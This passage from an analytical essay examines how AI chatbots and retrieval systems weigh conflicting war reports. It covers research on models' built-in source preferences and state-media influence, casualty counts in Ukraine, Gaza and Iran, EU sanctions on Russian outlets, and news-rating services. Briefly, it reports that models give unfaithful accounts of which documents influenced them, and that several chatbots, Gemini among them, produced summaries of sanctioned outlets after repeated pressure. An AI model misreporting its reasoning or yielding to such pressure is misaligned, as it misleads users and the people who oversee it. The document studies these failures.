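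A model can also give less weight to a real source that it doesn't recognise. GPT-4.1 Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80 per cent of the time under its full name, but only 53 per cent under its X handle. Monitors and local reporters often publish first on social media during a war, so a system should match accounts to the organisations that run them before it compares sources.

### Newer models and better evidence

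Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including several from 2026, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models ran real searches for products, hotels and research papers. In all three fields, every model preferred some websites and avoided others, even among results that met the same number of the user's requirements. In the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences.

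The researchers then looked at pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the model picked only one of the two. When the worse result came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, the typical model picked the worse result 68 per cent of the time. It did so 2 per cent of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19 per cent when both sites were neutral.

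Differences between the pages could explain part of this, so the researchers also swapped the web addresses of equally good results. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same product 27 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a preferred site. For research papers, the difference was 14 points. These results apply only loosely to war, because a hotel listing states its price, while a ministry's statement may contain nothing to check. But the experiment shows that a source's name can outweigh visible evidence, even in recent models.

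Song and colleagues also showed how training could produce such a preference. They labelled pairs of products with the names of invented shops and trained three small models by rewarding them for choosing the better product. When one shop's name appeared on the better product 80 per cent of the time, the models later chose that shop in 70 to 75 per cent of cases where the products were equally good. When the name appeared equally often on better and worse products, they chose it about half the time.

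Models could have learned to prefer government sources in the same way. In training on questions about taxes, vaccines and passports, the best answer often comes from an official page. A model rewarded for using those pages may learn to trust governments on every subject, including ones where they are less reliable. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but a possible remedy is to include many training cases where the official account is false and another source is right.

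Missing information made the preference stronger. When a user asked for a low price and the page listed none, models sometimes justified choosing their preferred shop by reasoning that it was usually cheap. When the researchers added the same suitable price to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices made almost no difference, but telling them that the other shop was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points.

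War reports leave out more than shopping pages do. An army may announce that it killed 30 fighters without explaining how it counted them, and a model could then judge the claim by its general impression of the army. A general instruction to be neutral will probably help little. Designers could instead give the model specific facts, such as that the army had no troops at the site, or attach a reliability score to each document.

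### Noticing a conflict and explaining it

In Naphade's tests, models detected contradictions between their documents in about 90 per cent of cases or more. They were worse at identifying which side each document took, and worse still at explaining their own answers. When Naphade asked Llama which document had influenced it most, then removed the documents one by one to check, Llama was right on only 26 per cent of questions. Random guessing would score about 11 per cent, since each question had about nine documents. A model's explanation that it "relied on the monitoring group" is therefore weak evidence that it did.

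Explaining a dispute to a reader is harder than detecting one. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,814 real questions, each with about ten paragraphs from the web. The paragraphs explicitly contradicted one another in 57 per cent of the questions. Models had to group the paragraphs by the answer they supported, cover all the answers and give the reasons for each. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell well short, though newer models have since replaced them.

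### State media and the language of the question

A model also has its own account of the conflict, learned in training, and this account can vary with the language of the question. The fullest evidence comes from *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the *Nature* study behind Good Authority's article. In a public collection of Chinese training text, the study found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, with long passages that matched news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3 and 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

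Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer who excluded state media domains from the training data would miss most of them.

To test the effect of such text, the team trained a small Llama 2 model further. After 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates and ordinary Chinese web text both had weaker effects. The language itself therefore accounts for part of the shift, and state scripting adds to it.

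The researchers could not retrain commercial models, so they compared those models' answers in different languages. GPT-3.5's answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The researchers also looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers. Models portrayed the government more favourably in the local language in countries where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and other differences between the countries could contribute to it.

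Those audits date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, a co-author of the study, repeated the main tests on newer models and found the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Good Authority shows this pattern for GPT-5.5. The newer models could also complete more phrases from Chinese state media word for word. DeepSeek V4 Pro was strongly favourable to China in both Chinese and English, so asking in English does not always avoid the problem.

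A model's developer may matter as well as the language. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares how models from different regions judge political figures, and finds that the regional divide largely follows the language divide. It cautions that the causes are hard to separate, since a developer's region influences the training data, the languages a model supports and the rules for moderating its answers.

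These studies measured how favourably models describe governments and did not test whether they get the facts of a battle right. But a model that has learned a government's general account of a war may rate that government's version of a new strike as more plausible. The question's language can also change the search terms, and therefore which pages the system retrieves. Designers could check for both effects by asking the same question in both belligerents' languages and a third. If the Russian and Ukrainian answers attribute the same missile to different armies, at least one is wrong, and the system should recheck the documents before replying.

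## The records of belligerents, governments, exile groups and independent monitors

A rater can learn a source's reliability only from claims that somebody later checked. In war, death counts are among the easiest claims to check, because most deaths leave a grave, a family or an entry in a register.

### Russian and Ukrainian losses

In September 2022 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, said that 5,937 Russian soldiers had died in Ukraine. Russia has given no official total since then and dismisses independent estimates, according to Hancock's *Official Russian Data Shows 450,000 Killed in War, Death Rate Accelerating* (2026).

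Mediazona, an independent Russian outlet, works with the BBC's Russian service and volunteers to list Russia's war dead by name, using relatives' posts, local news and statements by regional authorities. This is the main check on Russia's silence about its losses. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* (2026) warns that the list is incomplete because not every death is publicly reported.

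In November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, gave reporters millions of death records taken from Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) describes how its reporters checked the files against their own list, the national register of inheritance cases, other leaked databases, court rulings and Rosstat's published statistics. These checks make a wholesale forgery very unlikely, though they are somewhat weaker for recent deaths because Rosstat stopped publishing mortality data in mid-2025.

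The resulting figures differ enormously, mostly because they count different things:

| Origin of the figure | What it counts | Up to | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's defence minister | Russian soldiers killed | September 2022 | 5,937 |
| Mediazona and the BBC | Dead soldiers identified by name | Early November 2026 | 285,881 |
| Leaked state records | Registered military deaths | September 2026 | at least 490,000 |
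| Mediazona and Meduza | Registered deaths and estimated unregistered ones | September 2026 | about 700,000 |
| Ukraine's General Staff | Russian casualties | 28 November 2026 | 1,650,986 |

Even the state's own records are incomplete, according to Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), because they leave out soldiers whose deaths are not yet registered, and late registrations have grown sharply since 2024. Farrell (2026), in *Russian war death toll likely near 700,000*, reports that Mediazona has documented more than 160,000 cases of missing soldiers since 2023, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those soldiers later turned out to be alive.

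The leak also provides a check on the independent researchers' estimates. In January 2025 experts told the BBC that the named list held 45 to 65 per cent of all Russian deaths, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Researchers put Russian death toll in Ukraine at over 160,000* (2025). Applied to the 285,881 names of November 2026, that range gives 440,000 to 635,000 deaths. The registered total is within this range and the full estimate is above it, so the experts, if anything, underestimated the deaths.

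The Ukrainian figure of 1.65 million comes from the General Staff's daily tally. The Kyiv Independent's *General Staff* (2026) uses the word "lost" in its headline but describes the figure as casualties, which normally include the wounded. A model that compared it with the 490,000 registered deaths could wrongly conclude that Ukraine had exaggerated threefold. If about 700,000 of the 1.65 million died, there were roughly 1.4 wounded soldiers for each dead one. That ratio is low for a modern war, though drones and failed evacuations may explain it. The total therefore does not look greatly inflated, even though it comes from a belligerent with a strong motive to inflate it.

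Ukraine's claims about destroyed equipment are less reliable. Oryx, an open-source project, counts a vehicle only when it has a photograph or video of the loss. In February 2023 it listed more than 1,700 lost Russian tanks, while Ukraine's General Staff claimed over 3,300. Oryx's number is a minimum, because some lost tanks were never photographed, but Ukraine's may also be too high, because a gunner who sees smoke can mistake a hit for a kill. Russia has made worse claims about enemy equipment. In July 2022 its defence ministry said it had destroyed American-made HIMARS rocket launchers. American officials denied this, and the first visually confirmed loss of a HIMARS came in March 2024.

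Ukraine has also understated its own dead. President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a figure of 43,000 in December 2024. By then UALosses, an anonymous project that collects obituaries, had listed more than 60,000 names. Both governments have published low figures for their own deaths, but Russia published none in 2024, so Ukraine was much closer to the truth that year.

### The Gaza Health Ministry's count

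The best independent evidence suggests that the death toll reported by Gaza's Health Ministry is too low. Many Israeli officials expected it to be inflated because the ministry is part of a government run by Hamas.

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 Gazan households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers first listed everyone who had lived in the household just before the war, then asked what had happened to each person. This order made it harder for respondents to include dead relatives from other households. Of 9,729 people listed, 393 had died violently. After weighting the sample to match the population, the researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The Gaza health ministry's figure for the same period was 49,090,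 about 35 per cent lower. The share of women, children and older people among the dead was nearly the same, at 56 per cent in the survey and 54 per cent in the ministry's data.

The survey could not include families with no survivors, and its teams could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, although they did interview people displaced from there. It also counted an estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. These limitations probably bias the estimate downward, though any over-reporting of deaths by relatives would bias it upward.

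The demographer Sergio DellaPergola and the researcher Mark Zlochin criticized the survey in a letter to the same journal. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *Study Challenges Reliability of Widely Cited Gaza Mortality Survey*, they found that one interview team had recorded about a quarter of the violent deaths, that GPS data showed departures from the sampling plan, and that split families might have reported the same death twice. Spagat and colleagues had already rerun their analysis without that team, which reduced the estimate to 64,100. They attribute the team's high count to its work in heavily bombed areas and in shelters for bereaved families. An opinion piece in The Jewish Chronicle argues for dropping a second team too, because both teams recorded improbably small households with few children. It says this cuts the estimate by more than a fifth and brings it within the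 margin of error of the ministry's number.

Cutting the survey's estimate by about a fifth would leave roughly 60,000 deaths, still more than the ministry reported. These corrections therefore reduce the apparent undercount but do not support the charge that the ministry inflated its figures. If the sample is as unrepresentative as the critics believe, the survey cannot establish an undercount either, and the case for the ministry's figures has to rest on its list of names.

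That list had faults. Epstein found in *Assessing the Gaza Death Toll After Eighteen Months of War* that the ministry removed 1,896 names between October 2024 and March 2025. Almost 90 per cent had come from an online form for relatives, and the ministry had at first added entries from the form without vetting them. Some of those people had died naturally and others were in prison. An earlier audit began after living Gazans complained that the ministry had listed them as dead.

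The list looked better a year later, when Epstein reviewed almost 70,000 entries for the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. *Israeli Analysis Affirms Gaza Health Ministry's Official Palestinian Death Count* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that he found 24 duplicates and 38 problems with identity numbers, and that he now thinks the list is largely accurate and may slightly undercount the dead. A valid identity number does not prove that its owner is dead, however. The Israeli historian Lee Mordechai estimates that around 1 per cent of the entries, or about 700, are wrong.

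The ministry's track record does not cover everything it publishes. Its list does not separate fighters from civilians, and the ministry attributes every death to Israel. A model could reasonably cite the list for how many people died, but not for how many of them were civilians.

The Government Media Office, also run by Hamas, has a much worse record on the same subject. Epstein compared its figures for 23 March 2025 with the ministry's. The totals were identical, but the media office reported 4,916 more women and children and 4,916 fewer men. Its two releases that spring implied that 122 women and children had died in seven weeks, when the ministry had counted at least 417 in less than a week. The media office had neither the authority nor the staff to collect death reports, but the UN relayed its figures for months, and news outlets often attributed them to the ministry.

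### Admissions and denials

On 8 March 2022 President Vladimir Putin said that conscripts were not fighting in Ukraine and would not. Mediazona has since confirmed that at least three conscripts died on the first day of the invasion. By 9 March Putin had ordered military prosecutors to find out how conscripts had reached the combat zone, and that order was better evidence of whether conscripts were there than his denial.

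An army's admission is stronger evidence than its denial because an army is less likely to make a false admission than a false denial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army denies hitting a hospital 90 per cent of the time when it did so and 99 per cent of the time when it did not. The denial's likelihood ratio for guilt is 0.90 divided by 0.99, or about 0.9, so it hardly changes the odds. If the army admits responsibility in 5 per cent of cases when it is guilty and in 0.1 per cent when it is innocent, perhaps because a spokesman misread a report, the admission's ratio is 50. Denials from an army that often admits its mistakes are stronger evidence, because such an army is less likely to deny a strike it carried out.

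An admission can be accurate even when the rest of the statement is false. After the cruiser *Moskva* sank in April 2022, Russia's defence ministry said that one sailor had died and 27 were missing. Mediazona later also listed 28 killed and missing. But the ministry blamed the sinking on an onboard fire and a storm, while Ukraine and American officials said two Ukrainian missiles had hit the ship. The families of the 28 would have noticed their absence, but few outsiders could inspect the wreck to check what sank it.

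Israel's apparent acceptance of the Gaza toll is harder to grade. In January 2026 Israeli media quoted an official who estimated that about 70,000 Gazans had been killed, not including the missing. *Israel broadly accepts Gaza ministry death toll* (Camino Gonzalez, 2026) reports that an army spokesman then said the figures did not reflect official data. The official's estimate goes against Israel's interest, which makes it credible, but it was anonymous and the army did not endorse it. It may not be independent either. *The IDF admits killing 70,000 Palestinians in Gaza*, a *Haaretz* article republished by Jews for Justice for Palestinians, notes that the army had published no casualty data of its own for the other side in this war. If the official took the number from the ministry's list, his estimate does not corroborate the ministry's toll.

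In earlier Gaza wars both sides published totals. According to figures Wilkins takes from *Haaretz*, the Palestinian count was 23 per cent higher than Israel's in 2008–09, 8 per cent higher in 2014 and 10 per cent higher in 2021, while Israel's was 11 per cent higher in 2012. Since the two sides were enemies and counted separately, totals this close are good evidence for each other.

Some admissions benefit the speaker. Armed groups claim attacks they did not carry out because the claim brings recruits and money, and a captured soldier may confess to whatever his captors want. Before giving an admission extra weight, a rater has to ask whether it went against the speaker's interests.

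### Governments outside the fighting

On 18 February 2022, President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade Ukraine. The invasion began six days later. The United States had spent months releasing intelligence about the Russian build-up, and commercial satellite images let outsiders confirm where the troops were.

The troops' positions did not show whether they would invade. France had access to much of the same evidence, but its armed forces chief, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that French intelligence had thought Russia would lose too much by invading. American officials correctly judged that Russia intended to invade, but many of them wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. That forecast depended partly on how well Russian and Ukrainian troops would fight, which analysts cannot measure by counting tanks in satellite images.

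In September 1981 U.S. Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced physical evidence that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were using fungal toxins as weapons. The accusation was probably wrong from the start. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" that made people ill, but scientists found that the yellow spots consisted largely of pollen and matched the droppings of wild honeybees. British and American military laboratories could not reproduce the most important toxin findings. The United States never formally withdrew the accusation, and some former officials still defend it.

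In both cases the American government was outside the fighting and had a rival to embarrass. In 2022 it reported on activity that its satellites and intercepts are built to observe. In 1981 it relied on a few leaf samples, uncertain chemistry and interviews with refugees, and its claim about the toxins was much more specific than that evidence could support.

### Natanz and the claims that followed

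The National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI) is an exile coalition dominated by the People's Mojahedin, a group that wants to overthrow the Islamic Republic. On 14 August 2002 it told reporters in Washington about two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. It described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel. American analysts later used satellite images to identify the site as a probable uranium enrichment plant, and international inspectors saw centrifuges there in February 2003.

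The NCRI's disclosure of the Natanz site was right about its location and secrecy but partly wrong about its purpose. Nobody outside the group knows for certain how it got the information. American intelligence was probably already watching Natanz, and several journalists have reported that Israel passed the details to the NCRI. If Israel did, the disclosure is better evidence of Israel's access to secret information than of the NCRI's.

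The group was right again in early 2003 about the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, where inspectors later found traces of enriched uranium. Then its record deteriorated. In September 2010 it announced an enrichment site in tunnels near Abyek, and American officials replied that they had known of the tunnels for years and had no reason to think they were nuclear. In February 2015 it announced another underground enrichment plant, in a Tehran suburb, and presented as evidence a photograph of a heavy door taken from the website of an Iranian company that sells safes. The arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues examined the site and concluded that it belonged to a firm that makes identity documents.

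A rater who gave the NCRI a high letter grade on nuclear sites in 2003 would have been misled by that grade in 2015. Like the Iraqi National Congress, the NCRI had a constant motive to make its enemy look dangerous, which cannot explain why some of its claims were right and others wrong. The checkable part of each claim was a better guide. Natanz was a huge construction site visible from above, while the 2015 claim depended on halls that nobody could see and a picture that anyone could have copied.

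### Three death tolls for one crackdown

In January 2026, shortly before the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. The published tolls differed more than tenfold:

- The government announced 3,117 deaths, a number that included members of the security forces. The president's office later released almost 3,000 names.
- HRANA, a rights group based in the United States, had confirmed just over 7,000 deaths by mid-February, with more than 11,000 further cases under review. It relies on a network of activists inside Iran and checks deaths one at a time.
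- Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster in London, put the toll at more than 36,500, citing classified documents, medical staff and witnesses. It had reported 12,000 less than two weeks earlier.

The government had access to every morgue and the strongest motive to give a low number. It had also cut off the internet, which made other counts harder. Its figure is best read as an admission that at least about 3,000 people died. HRANA's confirmed total is also a minimum, and a model should not add the cases under review until they are confirmed. Iran International's figure may be closer to the truth than either, because a confirmed count taken during a blackout misses many victims. However, outsiders cannot examine the documents behind that figure, so they cannot tell whether it is sound or inflated.

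HRANA and Iran International are both exile sources, but HRANA deserves a higher grade on this subject because it publishes how it calculated each number and separates what it has confirmed from what it suspects.

### Why verified counts are minimums

A monitor that counts only confirmed deaths will usually report too few. Håvard Hegre, a co-author of the Gaza survey, calls this "systematic under-reporting" in remarks published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). The errors do not cancel out, because requiring confirmation excludes real deaths that cannot be confirmed but rarely lets in false ones.

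The size of the gap also depends on access. By June 2022 the UN human rights office, whose staff could not work freely in Mariupol, had verified 1,348 civilian deaths in the Ukrainian port, which Russia had besieged and captured. It said the real toll was probably thousands higher. A model that compared verified deaths in Mariupol with those in a town under Ukrainian control might conclude that the siege had been relatively mild. The UN normally states that the true figures are likely to be higher, and an answer that omits this warning misrepresents a minimum count as the total.

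Airwars, a British organisation, tracks civilian harm incident by incident. It gathers and archives posts and reports in local languages and compares the victims' names with official lists. For the first 17 days of the Gaza war, it named 2,993 victims in almost 350 incidents, according to the Irish Examiner's *Nearly 3,000 Palestinians killed in first days of Gaza war*. The National (2024) reports that 74.7 per cent of the civilians Airwars identified were also among the names the Health Ministry had released.

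This overlap gives a rough estimate of how complete the official list was. If Airwars's names were a random sample of the dead, the ministry had recorded about three-quarters of all deaths. A later study in *The Lancet*, quoted by Airwars, compared the ministry's list with names from social media over a longer period and found an overlap of only 54 per cent (1,721 of 3,190), which is consistent with the collapse of the ministry's hospitals. However, the names are not a random sample. Families who post obituaries may also be more likely to report deaths to the ministry, in which case the ministry missed even more people than the overlap suggests.

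Airwars can establish that a named person probably died in a particular strike, and often which side was responsible. It can't count people whose deaths nobody posted about, and it rarely has evidence of what the attacker knew or intended.

Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from public images and data, has similar strengths and limits. Starting in 2014, it used photographs and videos posted online to trace the missile launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine to a Russian brigade. The official international investigation reached the same conclusion in 2018. Geolocation can show where and roughly when someone took a picture, and debris can identify a weapon. Showing who gave the order also requires intercepted calls or documents. Bellingcat has received money from the National Endowment for Democracy, which the US Congress funds. Readers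 should know about this funding, but they can repeat the geolocation themselves.

### The explosion at al-Ahli hospital

On the evening of 17 October 2023 an explosion killed many people in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City. The Health Ministry quickly blamed an Israeli air strike and said that at least 500 people had died. Major news organisations put the accusation in their headlines before any independent observer had seen the site. Israel said that a rocket fired by Palestinian Islamic Jihad had fallen short.

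In daylight, burned cars and a small crater were visible in a car park, and the hospital buildings were still standing. The ministry revised its toll to 471. American intelligence estimated between 100 and 300 deaths, probably towards the lower end. The United States, Britain, France and Canada all judged that a Palestinian rocket was the likely cause. Human Rights Watch reached a similar view in November but asked for a full investigation because it had no weapon fragments to examine. The research group Forensic Architecture disputes the rocket explanation.

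Israel's evidence also contained an error, although Israel was probably right about the cause. One of its main pieces of evidence was a video that seemed to show the rocket failing in flight. *The New York Times* later concluded that the object in the video had been launched from Israel and had exploded about two miles from the hospital.

Six days after the explosion, *The New York Times* published an editors' note saying that its early coverage had relied too heavily on Hamas's claims. The newspaper's general reputation did not make that coverage reliable, because on the first night it had no better access than its readers. A model should therefore grade newspaper reports from the first hours after a strike by how reliable the quoted spokesman is and whether he could have known what he claimed.

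The ministry's poor reporting on the night of 17 October does not contradict its good record on deaths. Its reliable totals came from hospitals and morgues that recorded each death individually. That night, it announced a round number within hours and made a judgment about a weapon that its doctors were not equipped to identify.

### Rating the source on the claim

These cases suggest six things that a rating should depend on:

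| Factor | Question for the rater |
|---|---|
| Access | Could this source have observed the event, or spoken to someone who did? |
| Competence | Does it have the skills and the system to establish this kind of fact? |
| Record | How often were its earlier claims of this kind right? |
| Motive | What would it gain if people believed the claim? |
| Outside control | Can a government, army or funder decide what it publishes? |
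| Correction | Does it withdraw mistakes publicly and say what changed? |

A model should first assess a source's access and competence, because a source that could not have found out the answer is guessing, however honest it is. Motive indicates the direction in which a source might mislead, but it is easier to overuse. A model relying on motive would have expected Gaza's Health Ministry to inflate its death toll, and the evidence contradicts that expectation.

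A long list of corrections may reflect careless work, careful checking or both. A program that counted each of the 1,896 names the ministry removed as an error would rank the ministry below the Government Media Office, which published no names that anyone could remove. The better test is whether the source found its errors before its critics did, and how much the corrections changed the total.

The evidence favours rating each source separately for each kind of claim, rather than giving a whole class of sources one rating. The two Gaza offices belong to the same class, answer to the same movement and reported on the same deaths, but only one is broadly reliable on the numbers. The ministry's reliability also differs between death totals and the causes of explosions.

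Grading by record is difficult in practice because most pairings of source and subject have little or no record. A militia that formed last month has never announced a death toll, and even the NCRI has made only a handful of nuclear claims that inspectors could check. In those cases the source's class is a reasonable starting point, since it at least indicates likely motives and access. The rater should mark a grade based on class as provisional and replace it as checked claims accumulate, beginning with the subjects on which the source has the most to gain from lying.

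## Who should set the reliability ratings

A model cannot research every source's record in the seconds before it answers, so most ratings must be made in advance. They can come from government bans on outlets, registries of who controls each outlet, or scores assigned by companies or volunteer groups. A developer can also leave the judgement to the model. Each arrangement gives someone power over what users learn about a war, so it matters whether the rater holds all belligerents to one standard, keeps its ratings current when a war begins, rates outlets separately by subject, and lets them contest their ratings.

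### Blocking state outlets

Maristany de las Casas recommends that chatbot companies blacklist Russian state-attributed sources. The best argument for blacklisting is that a page the model never reads cannot mislead it. Telling a model to be careful is a weaker protection, since the models that Schuster and colleagues tested still favoured repeated claims when told to ignore repetition.

But a belligerent's statements are evidence of its position, and they are sometimes true. The "state-attributed" category includes official channels, so the blacklist would remove Russia's foreign ministry as well as RT. Gemini cited a 2024 ministry report on "terrorist crimes committed by the Kiev regime". A user who asks what Moscow alleges needs a report like that.

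Supporters of blocking can reply that news agencies quote important Russian statements and add context. That works for a presidential speech, but less well for a regional governor's notice of a soldier's death, the kind of statement Mediazona uses to count Russian losses. A narrower rule would let the model open official pages to check what a government has said, but not treat them as proof of what happened.

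### The EU ban and chatbots

In the EU, blocking some outlets may already be a legal duty. Since March 2022, Article 2f of Regulation 833/2014 has forbidden "operators" to broadcast content from listed Russian outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it. RUSI's *Defending Democracy* counts 32 outlets on the list, including RIA Novosti but not TASS, although the Russian state owns both. Lithuania and Estonia have banned more outlets. TASS's absence from the EU list does not show that it is more accurate.

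The rules do not mention chatbots, but they are broad. In March 2022 the European Commission (2022) told technology companies in an informal email that search engines must keep links to RT and Sputnik, and even short descriptions of their content, out of results shown in the EU. In July 2026 the EU's highest court ruled in the case of three people accused of posting RT Germany videos on a blog funded by donations. *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2026) explains that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available, regardless of profit or the amount of content. The Commission then added this definition to its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), which already applied the ban to search engines. A chatbot that summarises an RT article and links to it gives the user more of the content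 than a search engine that shows one line of it.

The best counter-argument is that the Commission allows media to use extracts objectively to show what kind of information the banned outlets provide. An answer that quotes RT's account of a strike, states who controls RT and adds what investigators found seems to serve the same purpose, whereas a plain summary of RT's latest articles does not.

Reporters Without Borders asked for summaries of that second kind. The Insider reports that three chatbots complied, while Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but gave in after repeated requests. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that some chatbots had already opened pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. Those chatbots had the relevant fact but did not act on it.

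It is still unclear whether an allowance written for journalists also covers chatbots. Maristany de las Casas asked the Commission in October 2025 to clarify how the sanctions apply to chatbots, but the Commission's July 2026 guidance does not address this.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they create. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that a service that writes answers instead of listing links should count as a search engine under this law. In August 2026 the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, its first such decision about a chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The decision makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that rules for search engines do not apply to ChatGPT, though it does not settle the sanctions question.

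Outlets can challenge the ban in court, though RT France lost its case in July 2022, according to Protothema's *EU Court upholds suspension of RT operation* (2022). Kallas (2026) told members of the European Parliament that courts can annul listings and that the EU's member governments review them regularly. But an outlet cannot end its ban just by becoming accurate. According to the recitals reproduced in the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026), the measures should last until both the aggression against Ukraine and the outlets' propaganda have stopped.

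The ban applies to only one side of the war. The EU can defend this because Russia invaded Ukraine, but the invasion doesn't establish whose casualty figures are accurate. Ukrainian government bodies also list media with ties to the Kremlin, according to DFRLab, and Russia has blocked the BBC and Deutsche Welle since March 2022. A company that obeyed all these laws would answer users in Berlin and Moscow from very different sources. A legal ban is a reason to withhold a page where the ban applies, but it should not lower the page's reliability grade elsewhere.

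### Labelling who controls a source

Instead of the blacklist, Maristany de las Casas proposes that chatbots cite state-attributed pages with a clear label and explain their origin and ownership. Users can then still read admissions and official positions, and learn why the source might mislead.

Raters can apply the same test to state media in every country. The State Media Monitor, a database from the Media and Journalism Research Center, classifies state media by who funds them, who owns or manages them, and who controls their content. A publicly funded broadcaster with an independent newsroom therefore gets a different label from one whose content the government controls. NPR used this database in its test of chatbots, along with lists from the Finnish company CheckFirst, the American firm Recorded Future and the French government. France backs Ukraine, so a system that uses the French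 list should record where each label came from.

In April 2023, Twitter mislabelled NPR as "US state-affiliated media", the same description it used for RT, although its own policy had named NPR as an outlet that did not deserve the label. NPR replied that less than 1 per cent of its budget came directly from the federal government, and stopped posting. Twitter soon changed the wording to "government-funded" and then dropped such labels. It would have distinguished NPR from RT from the start if it had checked who controlled each outlet's editorial decisions.

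Readers also have to see the label. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation*, found that labels on RT's YouTube videos could reduce their influence, but only when viewers noticed them. A chatbot can say who controls the source in the sentence itself, as in "RT, which the Russian government controls, reported that...".

The main weakness of both labels and blacklists is that they miss copies and covert sites. GMF's *Catch Me If EU Can* describes "mirror" sites, identical copies of Russian state media websites on domains that nobody has blocked yet. The EU ban covers new domains that a listed outlet runs, but someone has to find them first. The EU keeps adding names, and Reuters' *EU imposes sanctions on two Russian entities* (2026) reports that it added the media platform Euromore in April 2026. Even known outlets can remain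 accessible. According to Science Feedback, the official Facebook accounts of eight sanctioned outlets remained open to EU users, most of them labelled as controlled by the Russian government.

Maristany de las Casas suggests that AI companies keep a shared, regularly updated list, which would spread both discoveries and mistakes to every chatbot. A search company could also label text instead of domains. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state news in training data by matching long passages, and the same method could identify an RT article republished on an Azerbaijani website. It would work less well on translations, which the Pravda network produces in large numbers.

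### Companies that score news sites

A label that names an outlet's owner does not tell the reader how often the outlet is right. NewsGuard employs journalists to judge this. They score each site out of 100 on nine criteria, and a site gets all the points for a criterion or none:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not repeatedly publish false or seriously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
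| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard advises caution with sites that score below 60. A site that failed the first two criteria but passed the other seven would score exactly 60, and so would avoid this warning. An exile newsroom that hides its owners, managers and writers to protect them from arrest would lose 17.5 points, even if every report were true. A retrieval system should therefore use the individual criteria as well as the total.

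NewsGuard has advantages over a government list. It publishes its reasons, and it contacts an outlet for comment before giving it a poor rating. It also set up special tracking of false claims soon after the invasion of Ukraine and again after the Gaza war began. But its site ratings have concentrated on a few Western countries, so they are least useful for the local outlets nearest the fighting.

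Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller American website founded by Dave Van Zandt, gives separate ratings for political bias and factual reporting. The factual rating depends largely on failed fact checks, sourcing and transparency. The bias rating runs from left to right, so it is little help in judging conflicting claims by the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin et al., 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally correlated highly. This is good evidence that the scores are not one company's whim, but weaker evidence that they are right, because raters often rely on the same fact checks. A high correlation across thousands of sites can also hide disagreement over the few that matter most in a particular war.

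### The dispute over NewsGuard

NewsGuard's best-known critics are American conservatives, who accuse it of marking down right-leaning outlets and costing them advertising. In November 2024 Brendan Carr, now chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, describing NewsGuard as part of a "censorship cartel". In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from NewsGuard. It also let the advertising group Omnicom buy a rival only on the condition that Omnicom not steer advertisements away from outlets because of their politics.

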